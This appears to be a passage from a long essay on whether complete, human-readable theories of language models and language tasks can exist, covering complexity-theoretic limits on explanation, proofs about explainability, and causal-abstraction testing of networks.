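Hinton's remark about pedestrians, that if simple rules worked the problem would have been solved ages ago, also applies to summarising. Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, came to a similar conclusion about language in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009). They pointed out that an informal and incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and suspected that theories of language might never be as elegant as the equations of physics. They advised accepting the complexity and relying on data, because in speech recognition and translation, simple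 statistical models trained on enormous amounts of text had outperformed elaborate models trained on less.

This is good advice for building systems, and it has worked on a scale few people expected. But it doesn't settle whether a theory exists, because an engineer can reasonably stop looking for one long before anyone knows that there isn't one.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to turn the record into a proof by contradiction. If people could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe what it does on every input. These rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such set of rules exists. Cheng concludes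 that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

The proof requires every expert system that anyone could build to be weaker than language models, but history shows this only for the ones people have built. An expert system equivalent to a language model would, by definition, be as capable as the model. The dispute is about whether such a system could exist and be readable.

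The trace of a network's arithmetic is already a complete set of explicit rules, and a person could read any single line of it. So the argument holds only if no *short* set of rules would do, and the failure of the 1980s programs is only indirect evidence of that. More fundamentally, Cheng argues that a description always loses something because language and formulas are discrete while networks are continuous. But he also counts Newtonian mechanics as a discrete description, and it describes continuous motion very accurately in a few lines.

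Readable rules may still describe some of a model's valuable behaviour, even if they can't describe all of its behaviour. For example, using reflexives correctly is valuable, and people have a good theory of which ones are correct. Cheng himself still sees a use for interpretability research in narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

### From "not found" to "does not exist"

A failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find something if it existed. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a short, complete theory of summarising exists. If past efforts would have found an existing theory 90% of the time, their failure should reduce that probability to about 9%. If they would have found it 30% of the time, the probability should fall only to about 41%.

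The search may not have been very thorough. Linguists mostly weren't looking for a theory of summarising. Many who study meaning deliberately set aside what words such as "lion" mean and study how meanings combine, because that was tractable. The builders of expert systems did want to capture whole abilities, but they relied on asking experts what they knew. Cheng explains why this failed by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. But speakers can't state Principle A either, and linguists found it by comparing grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. So experts' inability to state a rule is weak evidence that there is no rule.

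The same inference has also failed in the other direction. Futrell and Mahowald recall Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early neural network that learned English past tenses. Much of the critique was about the network's odd way of representing sounds. That criticism was valid, but later networks didn't use that representation, so the fault was not in neural networks as such. Anyone who concluded in 1990, from decades of disappointing results, that no neural network could hold a conversation would have been wrong.

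A further gap in Hinton's argument is that a theory can be short even when no simple rule gives the answers. Newton's laws take only a few lines to state, but no general formula gives the future positions of three bodies that attract one another, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, so astronomers compute them step by step. Language may be similar, with a short theory whose consequences take an enormous amount of computation to work out. The input such a theory would need makes this less likely, though. The three-body problem needs only a mass, a position and a velocity for each body, while a theory of summarising would need to draw on what readers know about libraries, budgets and mayors, and it isn't obvious that anyone could state this briefly.

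The sceptic's best evidence is probably the failure of hand-written theories. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that systems built on them in the 1960s and 1970s could represent complicated sentence structures, but broke down when people phrased things differently and struggled with ambiguity and context. One of them, SHRDLU, carried out English commands in a simulated world of toy blocks, which required little knowledge. As engineers moved to wider domains, they had to keep adding rules. If they were close to a compact theory, one might expect some of the new rules to make earlier ones unnecessary. This has happened in syntax, where one principle can replace many special cases, but there is little sign of it for the knowledge that summarising requires. A complete theory of such a task, if there is one, is therefore fairly likely to be long. The history of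 grammar-writing can't prove that it must be long, because that would take a mathematical argument.

### A reply to the pessimists

Futrell and Mahowald think that Hinton, Hendrycks and Hiscott are too pessimistic, because such pessimism implies that complex behaviour in general cannot be explained. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguistics already explains a good deal of it. Linguists can characterise which new sentences people will accept, how much languages vary and how speakers generalise from limited experience.

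Futrell and Mahowald add that the same linguistic concepts apply to language models. In a question such as "what did she buy?", "what" belongs with a gap after "buy", where the object would normally go. Linguists have long grouped such questions with other constructions that have similar gaps. Researchers who intervened on language models' internals found that the models also share structure between these constructions, although nobody had built the grouping into them. Without linguistics, the researchers would hardly have known to look for it. Futrell and Mahowald compare linguistic theory to Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists still use and now understand better because they also know about DNA.

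This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that language can't be explained at all, but it isn't a defence of complete theories, and Futrell and Mahowald don't offer it as one. They describe the reality of language as messy and fuzzy, with linguistic theory as a high-level account of it, and they doubt that anyone will find a tidy classical algorithm inside a brain or a large network. They hold that the patterns linguists describe are real even where no single mechanism corresponds to them. A sceptic about complete theories of summarising could agree with all of this.

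### Is the trained model itself the theory?

If people can't write down a complete theory of language, they may already have one in the form of a trained model. In "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language" (2023), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that large language models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than those of generative linguistics, the tradition Chomsky founded. He granted that a model's workings can be hard to figure out, but held that "the theory is certainly in there".

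In their reply, Kodner and colleagues compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and fitted the planets' movements with circles that moved on other circles. Ptolemy's system at first predicted those movements better than Copernicus's Sun-centred system, even though Copernicus was closer to the truth. They argue that a language model may likewise predict text better than any linguist can and still explain nothing.

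The comparison with Ptolemy is a good argument against treating prediction as proof of truth, but a weaker one against calling a language model a theory, because Ptolemy's system was a theory. Astronomers could read it, see what it implied about the planets and eventually reject it, whereas people can't read what a language model implies about language from its parameters.

Kodner and colleagues' other main argument is that Piantadosi confuses a theory with a tool for testing theories. He had suggested that a physicist could use a neural network to find out whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of the distance. They answer that the physicist already has two hypotheses, both from classical mechanics, and uses the network only to choose between them. Similarly, researchers have trained networks to predict the movements of three bodies, and nobody proposes replacing Newton's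 laws with them.

Piantadosi mentions some general ideas that the models embody. The models represent things by degrees, learn by predicting words, and start with few built-in constraints. Kodner and colleagues find these ideas too general to be a theory of language, and they dispute the claim about constraints because a network's design biases what it learns in ways that people don't understand well. The ideas could still be seen as the beginnings of a theory of learning, in which a system of this kind will acquire English if it gets enough text. People can understand that theory, but it doesn't determine whether "I love herself" is acceptable. A model's billions of parameters determine a probability for that sentence, but nobody can understand them. So neither the ideas nor the parameters meet the definition of a complete theory.

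A trained model also acquires language differently from a child, which counts against it as an account of the human ability. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion, or about 30,000 years' worth. Children also say "feeled" for "felt" in roughly 5 to 10% of cases, but almost never say "wang" for "winged" by analogy with "sang". Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks, including ones far more accurate than those of the 1980s, had repeatedly failed to reproduce this imbalance. Later networks may do better, but accuracy alone doesn't show that a network learns as children do.

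One of their complaints was that companies keep the workings and training data of their models secret, which makes the models unsuitable for science. This has become less serious. Futrell and Mahowald point to Pythia and OLMo, language models from non-profit organisations that publish the whole training process. But people still can't read an open model to see how it works.

### Models as experimental subjects

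Millière takes a position in between. He thinks linguists have been too quick to dismiss language models as mere records of how people use words, but he doesn't treat them as replacements for linguistic theory. He finds them most promising as idealised learners. Researchers can control all of a model's training data and intervene on what happens inside it, and they can't do either with a child.

English turns "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front, not the first "is" in the sentence, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Linguists have long asked how children learn this rule. Futrell and Mahowald describe experiments in which one kind of network, trained to turn statements into questions, learned a wrong rule based on word order. When researchers later used the same data with a different, more realistic training objective, the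 networks learned the rule based on structure. This shows that a learner can get the structural rule from data that had seemed to favour the wrong one, though not how children learn it, and anyone who claims that such a rule must be innate has to account for this result. Millière regards the evidence so far as tentative.

On this view, a language model is something linguists study to test theories, roughly as geneticists study fruit flies. Grammars may be similar. Nefdt (2025) explains in *The Philosophy of Linguistics* that Chomsky regards a grammar as a theory of a speaker's language faculty, while others, including Nefdt, see grammars as models. For instance, a grammar usually generates infinitely many sentences, although no speaker could produce them all. If the grammar is a model, this infinity can be a simplification that makes the mathematics easier and need not be a fact about speakers.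 In that case, both grammars and language models stand in for human language, and the important difference is that people can read a grammar.

### What makes one model explain more than another?

Researchers disagree about whether readability should matter. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that explaining data means deriving them from something true or, in a later version, showing that they are probable given something else that is probable. As van Deemter (2023) notes in *Dimensions of Explanatory Value in NLP Models*, Hempel did not require the explanation to be intelligible to us. This helps Piantadosi's case, because a model that nobody understands could still be an explanation.

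van Deemter derives three criteria from Hempel's later version. Performance is how well a model predicts the data, including data of new kinds. Indirect support is how well it fits with everything else we know. Parsimony is how simple it is. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a model M, data D and background knowledge X,

P(M | D, X) ∝ P(D | M, X) × P(M | X).

The first factor on the right is performance. The second is how plausible the model was before anyone looked at the data, which includes both indirect support and parsimony.

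He applies the criteria to the very small language task of choosing words to pick out an object in a scene, such as "the red ball". One model assumes that speakers are efficient, so the probability that they mention a property is proportional to the share of objects it rules out. If "red" rules out eight objects and "ball" rules out four, speakers are twice as likely to choose "red". This model takes two equations. A rival model adds that people prefer some properties regardless of how many objects they rule out, and often say more than they need to. It takes about a page of pseudo-code, but its descriptions were closer to what people said in an experiment.

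More complex models don't always perform better. In another task, models had to choose between a name, a pronoun and a description each time a text mentioned someone. On newspaper text, a model that used features chosen by linguists did better than several neural networks, although those networks are older and much smaller than today's language models.

A large language model performs very well but is far from parsimonious. One standard measure of parsimony halves a model's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes 16 trillion bits. If it predicted text better than a short grammar by one bit per word, it would make up for its length after about 16 trillion words. So a Bayesian with a strong bias towards simplicity could still end up preferring the language model to the grammar.

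But this comparison only measures how well each predicts the words people write. Like the trace, it doesn't show whether a summary of the library report is good. People could ask the model to rate the summary, but the rating might also be wrong, and they would need another standard to check it, such as their own judgment of what the report was about.

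## Can it be proved that no short, complete theory exists?

A mathematical proof could show that a short, complete theory of a language task is impossible, which decades of failed attempts can't. Since 2025, researchers have published theorems about how short an explanation of an AI system can be. Some of these theorems are correct, but they rule out a short theory of language only if language is complex in a way that nobody has proved it to be.

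### Things that may be their own simplest description

The idea behind these theorems goes back at least to a 1948 lecture by the mathematician von Neumann, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He considered how people see that shapes are alike, for example when they recognize a triangle with crooked sides. A person can start listing the ways shapes resemble each other, but the list has no obvious end. He suggested that the wiring of the visual part of the brain might be the simplest description of this resemblance, and that any description in words might be longer and harder to handle. Marr later had a similar thought about protein folding.

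Von Neumann's suggestion was only a possibility, but Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, gave reasons to expect that it holds for networks with broad, human-like abilities. They start with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. In the board game Go, nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position, and people have long tried to distil the game into books without much success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after a player has learned any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still improve their play a lot.

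They attribute this partly to the number of possible games of Go, which is more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸. But how hard a game is to describe depends on whether the good moves follow a pattern, not on the number of possible games. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Adding heaps can make the number of possible games as large as anyone likes, yet one rule gives perfect play: the player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and leaves an even number of 1s in every column.

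Their argument about knowledge of the world is better. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. Nobody could work out one of these facts from the others, so a full description of what people know has to include each of them. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are all alike and the effects of their past motion soon fade, but facts about balloons, budgets and mayors aren't interchangeable.

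Lillicrap and Kording point out that people can write the code to train a network in a few pages and understand it well, but can't explain how the trained network picks one Go move over another. They think it might be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and that researchers might want to look for a way to prove this.

### Measuring the shortest description

Any proof requires a measure of how short a description can be. The usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million repetitions of "01" take up two million characters, but a one-line program can print them. For a typical sequence of coin flips, no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself.

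Fewer than one sequence of *n* bits in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are 2ⁿ such sequences but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, and each program prints at most one sequence. Changing the programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another.

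Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A program of a few hundred lines could play Go perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but choosing its first move would take far longer than the age of the universe. So perfect Go has a short description, but players lack one they can use. The same can be true of a network. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. If a fixed procedure generated all the random choices in its training, the training code is a short, exact description of its millions of parameters.

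A short program is therefore not always a theory that people can grasp. The proofs about explanations rely only on the claim that an object with no short program has no short theory either, at least if the theory is precise enough for a computer to work out its implications.

### A simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates *f*. By the complexity gap theorem, if the Kolmogorov complexity of *g* is less than that of *f* by more than a certain constant, *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input.

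To prove the theorem, suppose *g* agreed with *f* on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the shortest program for *g* would also be a program for *f*. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for *f*, which is a contradiction. The theorem is correct and follows almost directly from the definition. How much it matters depends on where *g* goes wrong, which might be on an input that nobody will ever type.

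Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, weighted by how often each input occurs. This can be false if some inputs never occur. For example, suppose a model reads 20 bits and answers yes or no. If the first bit is 0, it always answers "no". If the first bit is 1, it looks up the answer in a random table with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, so its complexity is about 524,288 bits. If inputs that start with 1 never occur, the one-line explanation "it always answers no" matches the model on every input that does occur, so its average error is zero.

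The proof wrongly assumes that corrections to a simpler model will be short. Rao replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on all the inputs that occur, and then argues that adding corrections for the other inputs would give a description of the original model that is shorter than the shortest one. But the corrections can be as long as the original model, and in the example they are the whole table.

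If every input has a positive probability, the claim holds, but the error may be tiny. If one in a billion inputs starts with 1, the theory "it always answers no" is wrong on about one input in two billion.

Language is similar in that almost every possible string of characters is gibberish, and a network computes an output for each. Much of a network's complexity might lie in how it responds to gibberish, which a theory of summarising doesn't have to cover. Anyone protecting the network from attackers would have to care about those responses, though, because attackers search for strange strings that make models misbehave.

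Rao also argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even for smooth functions, whose output can't change faster than a certain rate. One can approximate such a function by dividing the input space into cells and storing one value for each. With ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions need 100 cells and twenty need 10²⁰. But that is the number of cells needed by a method that works for every smooth function, and a particular function may be much simpler. For example, a function that is zero everywhere is smooth in any number of dimensions, and "it is always zero" explains it completely. So Rao's lower bound, which is stated for all smooth functions, can only hold for the hardest ones.

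### Trading performance against explanation

Rao's theorem compares an explanation with one particular model, so a simpler model might still do the task equally well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to rule this out. They argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour, and people can interpret the explanation.

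Human interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang instead use one of its requirements, that the explanation be short. They count an explanation as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to any output.

They measure performance by log loss. If the model gives probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) to the output *y* that turns out to be right for input *x*, its log loss is −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*). A model that gave the right output a probability of 1/8 has a log loss of 3 bits, and one that was certain of it has a log loss of zero. For complexity they use *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when it is given *x*. Up to a constant and some logarithmic terms, their inequality is

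E[−log₂ *Q*(*Y* | *X*)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[*C*(*Y* | *X*)],

where E stands for the average over the inputs and outputs that occur in the environment, and the length is in bits. In words, the average log loss plus the average length of the explanation is at least the average complexity of the right outputs. A model with a low log loss in a complex environment therefore needs a long explanation.

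One can use an explanation to compress outputs. A completely faithful explanation gives the probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) of every output *y* for an input *x*. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, uses these probabilities to assign shorter codes to more likely outputs, and the code for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct *y* from *x*, so their total length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so.

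Suppose the environment responds to every input with 1,000 fair coin flips. Nearly all of these outputs have a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible model gives every sequence the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and has a log loss of 1,000 bits. The log loss alone equals the right-hand side of the inequality, so the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. The short explanation "each flip is heads with probability one half, whatever came before" is complete.

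Complex outputs are therefore compatible with a short, complete theory if the complexity is due to chance. Some of the complexity of language may be due to chance. A theory that gave the right probability for each possible summary of the library report would not have to predict who writes which summary.

Suppose the environment looks up its responses in a table with 1,024 entries, one for each input, and each entry is a fixed, random sequence of 1,000 bits. A model that has memorised the table has a log loss of zero, so all of the complexity has to go into the explanation. Explaining the model's response to one input takes about 1,000 bits, so explaining the whole table takes about 1,024,000 bits. That is more than four times the world record for memorising digits of pi, which Suzuki and Wang put at 233,000 bits at most.

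The inequality gives only the smaller of these numbers. It deals with one input at a time, so it implies only that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as an explanation of a single response, or 1,000 bits. This makes it weak for language tasks. A 600-character text can't be much more complex than its own length, because a program can simply contain the text and print it. So if a model writes 600-character summaries, the inequality can't show that its explanation must be much longer than a 600-character paragraph, which people can easily grasp. Suzuki and Wang mention that one could count the numbers inside the network as part of its output. That would make the outputs much longer and might raise the bound, but the bound would then apply to theories of the network, not of the task.

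Treating many inputs as one gives a stronger result. If the model receives all 1,024 inputs in a row, its responses form a single output with a complexity of about 1,024,000 bits. The explanation hardly gets longer, since it only needs an extra instruction to repeat the process for each input. The inequality then gives the right length for the whole table. For a language model, one could combine millions of prompts. The explanation would then have to be at least as long as the complexity of all the right outputs together, minus the model's total log loss.

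### Is language more like the coins or the table?

The inequality allows a short theory if the complexity of language comes mainly from chance, as with the coin flips, but not if it comes mainly from fixed and arbitrary facts, as with the table. The answer depends on how far the complexity of the outputs exceeds their entropy, the lowest average log loss any model can achieve. Suzuki and Wang prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the environment always gives the same extremely complex output, so the entropy is zero. Their proof shows only that such environments exist, and language may not be one of them.

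Suzuki and Wang themselves call the complexity of language a hypothesis. They support it by pointing out that nobody could write programs that generated good text before large language models. This argument resembles Hinton's about pedestrians and is equally indirect. They see little hope of calculating the complexity in practice, and expect future AI development to support the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is also very close to the conclusion. Suppose a short theory gave the exact probability of every output. A model that followed this theory would have the lowest possible log loss, which is the entropy. By the inequality, the complexity of the outputs could exceed the entropy by at most about the length of the theory. So anyone who assumes that the complexity is far above the entropy has already assumed that no such theory exists.

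The inequality applies to good models as well as perfect ones. If the complexity exceeds the entropy by a million bits, a model whose log loss is 1,000 bits above the entropy still needs an explanation of about 999,000 bits. Accepting slightly worse performance therefore shortens the explanation very little.

It may also be impossible to prove the hypothesis. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for any system of axioms that proves nothing false, there is a limit, *L*, and nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than *L*. If such a proof existed, a program shorter than *L* could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then output the object in question. The object's complexity would then be less than *L*, which contradicts the proof. For the usual axioms of mathematics, *L* is probably no more than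 a few thousand characters. So although counting shows that most long sequences are complex, nobody can prove from these axioms that the shortest exact description of a particular language model is longer than a few pages.

This obstacle goes away if we only consider programs that finish within a fixed time limit, because one could in principle run all the short ones and see what they do. The restriction would be reasonable, since a theory is of little use to people if its consequences take too long to work out. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on running time to future work.

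Even without a proof, people can estimate how much a theory would have to contain. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about their own language, nearly all of it about the meanings of words. As text, this would be about as long as two or three novels, which a person could read in a few days. But summarising also takes knowledge of the world. Lillicrap and Kording think that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and have more than a few bytes and possibly megabytes of information about each. This comes to 3 megabytes at a hundred bytes per category, or 30 gigabytes at a megabyte per category. Reading 30 gigabytes day and night would take about 60 years at the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume. With estimates this far apart, we can conclude little about whether a person could read a complete theory of summarising,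 though even 3 megabytes is too much to keep in mind at once.

### Theories that are nearly complete, or too long for one person

Even if language is as complex as Suzuki and Wang suppose, their theorem rules out only perfectly faithful explanations. It doesn't apply to an explanation that gets every probability right to within 1%.

Suzuki and Wang prove that a complete and true theory can be enormously longer than one that is very slightly false, which is quite encouraging for theories that are nearly right. Their example starts with a simple probability distribution over all possible texts and moves a tiny amount of probability to one extremely complex text. An exact theory of the new distribution has to identify that text, so it is very long. A theory that ignores the change is short and predicts almost equally well. They use this example to show that the complexity of the true distribution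 is the wrong thing to measure. Finding out how close people's actual explanations of language models come to the truth requires experiments.

Theories that are roughly right can be ruled out only if the subject is close to random. Rao claims that for almost any random yes-or-no function, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could list 60% of the answers and guess "no" for the rest, which would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. But Rao's counting argument does work for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table, so a typical random function has no short theory that is even roughly right. Language can't be like that throughout, since a short rule predicts the form of the verb in countless sentences that nobody has written yet.

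Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications we should give up on completely faithful explanations, explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter, and design rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. The exception is where a simpler model is good enough, because people can then use that model instead and may be able to explain it completely.

A complete theory might also be long but possible to understand in parts. Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long, whatever it contains. They consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow if it is very regular, and reply that a regular explanation could be made shorter. This is right, but the random table isn't regular, and it is still easy to use. Anyone who wants to know the response to input 37 can look up that entry and ignore the other 1,023.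 Similarly, no doctor knows all of medicine, but doctors can usually find the part they need.

A theory of language might resemble a reference library, with a chapter on reflexive pronouns and an entry on newspapers. Whether this would work depends on how much the parts interact. Understanding the story of John and the fly requires facts about newspapers that the text gives readers no cue to look up. If any entry might bear on any sentence, someone who has read only a few entries can't be sure they were the right ones.

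Such a library could settle every case without any one person grasping all of it. Whether it would be a complete theory depends on whether "short enough for people to grasp" means that one person can grasp the whole or that many people can each grasp a part. The proofs don't help decide this, because they only concern total length.

### Finding an explanation can be infeasible even if one exists

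A short explanation of a network might exist but take too much computation to find. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. Most large models contain multilayer perceptrons. A circuit is any subset of the units, with the connections between them. It is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network. The problem is to determine whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of units.

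A network of only 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Nobody has found fast methods for those problems despite decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe none exist.

The proof uses one of these other problems, that of deciding whether a group of people includes *k* people who all know each other. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any such group into a network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 units exactly when the group includes *k* people who all know each other. When *k* is 4, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units. A fast method for finding the smallest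 circuits could therefore also be used to solve the acquaintance problem quickly.

The problem is equally hard, in this sense, if the circuit has to give the right output for every possible input rather than just one. It remains hard when the circuit is small and the network's weights are limited in size. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that even approximate answers are infeasible to compute. These results suggest that being able to observe and change everything inside a network doesn't make it easy for researchers to extract theories from it.

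But these results are about how hard it is to find a small circuit, not whether one exists. A network's smallest sufficient circuit could have only 12 units and still take a very long time to find. The results also cover only the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues designed the networks in the proof to be hard, and networks that learned a task from examples may have more structure that helps with the search.

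Researchers can also use methods that don't always find the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that needs about four times as much computation each time the number of places it covers in the network doubles. If most computer scientists are right, no method this fast can find the smallest circuit in every network, but this method may often find a small one.

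People can also recognise a pattern without searching for it systematically. The researchers who worked out how a small network does modular addition noticed that its internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves, which mathematicians had been describing with Fourier's methods for about two hundred years. They didn't test every subset of the network's units.

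## How is a theory of a task tested against a network, and can rival theories both pass?

Researchers usually test a theory of how a network does a task by changing something inside the network and checking whether its output changes as the theory predicts. They can't rely on the network's answers alone, because a network that adds by carrying gives the same sums as one that uses a Fourier transform. But more than one theory can pass the internal test too, and almost any theory can if researchers apply it loosely enough.

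### Testing a theory of adding three numbers

The test relies on causal abstraction, in which a simple causal model correctly describes the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9.

Researchers first write the theory as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. Suppose the theory is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. For the input (*x*, *y*, *z*), the model has an intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*, and an output, *S* + *z*. They then align these variables with parts of the network. They might guess that a certain group of units in the second layer holds *S*.

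To test the guess, researchers use two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. They run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen units. Then they run it on the base, but overwrite those units' activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish. This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

Finally, they compare the output with the theory's prediction. In the theory, the swap changes *S* from 3 to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves *z* at 3, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network outputs 12, the theory passes. If it still outputs 6, the answer without the swap, the network isn't using those units to carry the sum of the first two numbers. If it outputs 15, the units probably carry the sum of all three.

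Passing one swap test is weak evidence for a theory, because rival theories can predict the same output. The network might instead add the last two numbers first. If the units held that sum, the swap would give 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12. Swapping the sum of the first and third numbers would give 12 too. The source (4, 6, 9) distinguishes the three theories, which predict 13, 16 and 15. With 1,000 possible inputs there are a million pairs of base and source, and a computer can try them all. Geiger, Lu and colleagues show that if the network matches the theory on every pair, both for these units and for the part that carries the third number, then the theory is a causal abstraction of the network.

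*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar comparison of rival theories for GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At a given layer, the network might have added none of the numbers, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. Each possibility is a separate causal model to test at each layer.

Researchers can also train a separate classifier, known as a probe, to read the sum off the activations. This is weaker evidence than a swap, which shows whether the network uses the information, because a probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

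### Finding a variable that no unit holds

A variable in the theory often doesn't correspond to any particular units. Suppose one unit holds *u* = *S* + *z* and another holds *v* = *S* − *z*. Neither unit holds *S* by itself, but *S* is half of *u* + *v*, and *z* is half of *u* − *v*. For the base (1, 2, 3), *u* is 6 and *v* is 0. For the source (4, 5, 6), *u* is 15 and *v* is 3. To swap only *S*, researchers convert both pairs into *S* and *z*, combine the source's *S* = 9 with the base's *z* = 3, and convert back. This gives *u* = 12 and *v* = 6, which they write into the network.

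This alignment is linear, because each converted number is a weighted sum of the original ones. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents a method that searches for linear alignments automatically. One of its successes was on a task from animal psychology, in which a participant sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers suspected that a network trained on this task compared the objects in each pair and then compared the results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, they couldn't confirm this by assigning the theory's variables to sets of units, but a linear alignment revealed this structure.

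### What would an accuracy of 87% mean?

Nobody can try every pair of inputs for a language task, so researchers try a sample. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the theory predicts. An accuracy of 87% doesn't mean that the theory explains 87% of the network's behaviour, or that the theory has an 87% chance of being true.

How impressive 87% is depends on how well a bad theory would score. In the adding task, if researchers chose units that have no effect on the output, the network would still match the theory for the 6.7% of pairs in which the first two numbers have the same sum in the base and the source. Such units would score 50% in a yes-or-no task where half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer.

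The pattern of failures in the other 13% of swaps also matters. The theory may be roughly right everywhere if the failures are scattered evenly, but it is missing something about negation if they are all on sentences with a negation. If researchers tried only 100 swaps, the accuracy over all swaps could easily be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

A theory is an exact abstraction of a network if every intervention on the theory's variables has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. An approximate abstraction may have some mismatches, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how good the approximation is.

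Adding exceptions can often make an approximate theory exact. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one mismatched pair as matching. The theory "it checks whether the objects match" is slightly false, but adding "except for this pair" makes it exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that strictly speaking the network implements the theory with the exception, but that the simpler one may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network has *mistaken* one pair for a match. For a language task, the list of exceptions might be so long that an exact theory would be too long for people to grasp.

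### Why almost any theory can pass

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive definition of computing, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because someone can label the object's successive states with the program's steps. The usual reply is that the object's causes and effects have to match the program's, including in situations that never arise. Interchange interventions test for this kind of match, but they may not solve the problem.

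Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that rival theories can both pass if researchers may use any alignment between theory and network. Under fairly weak assumptions, every theory that gives the right answers is then an abstraction of every network that gives them. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each layer and each possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output.

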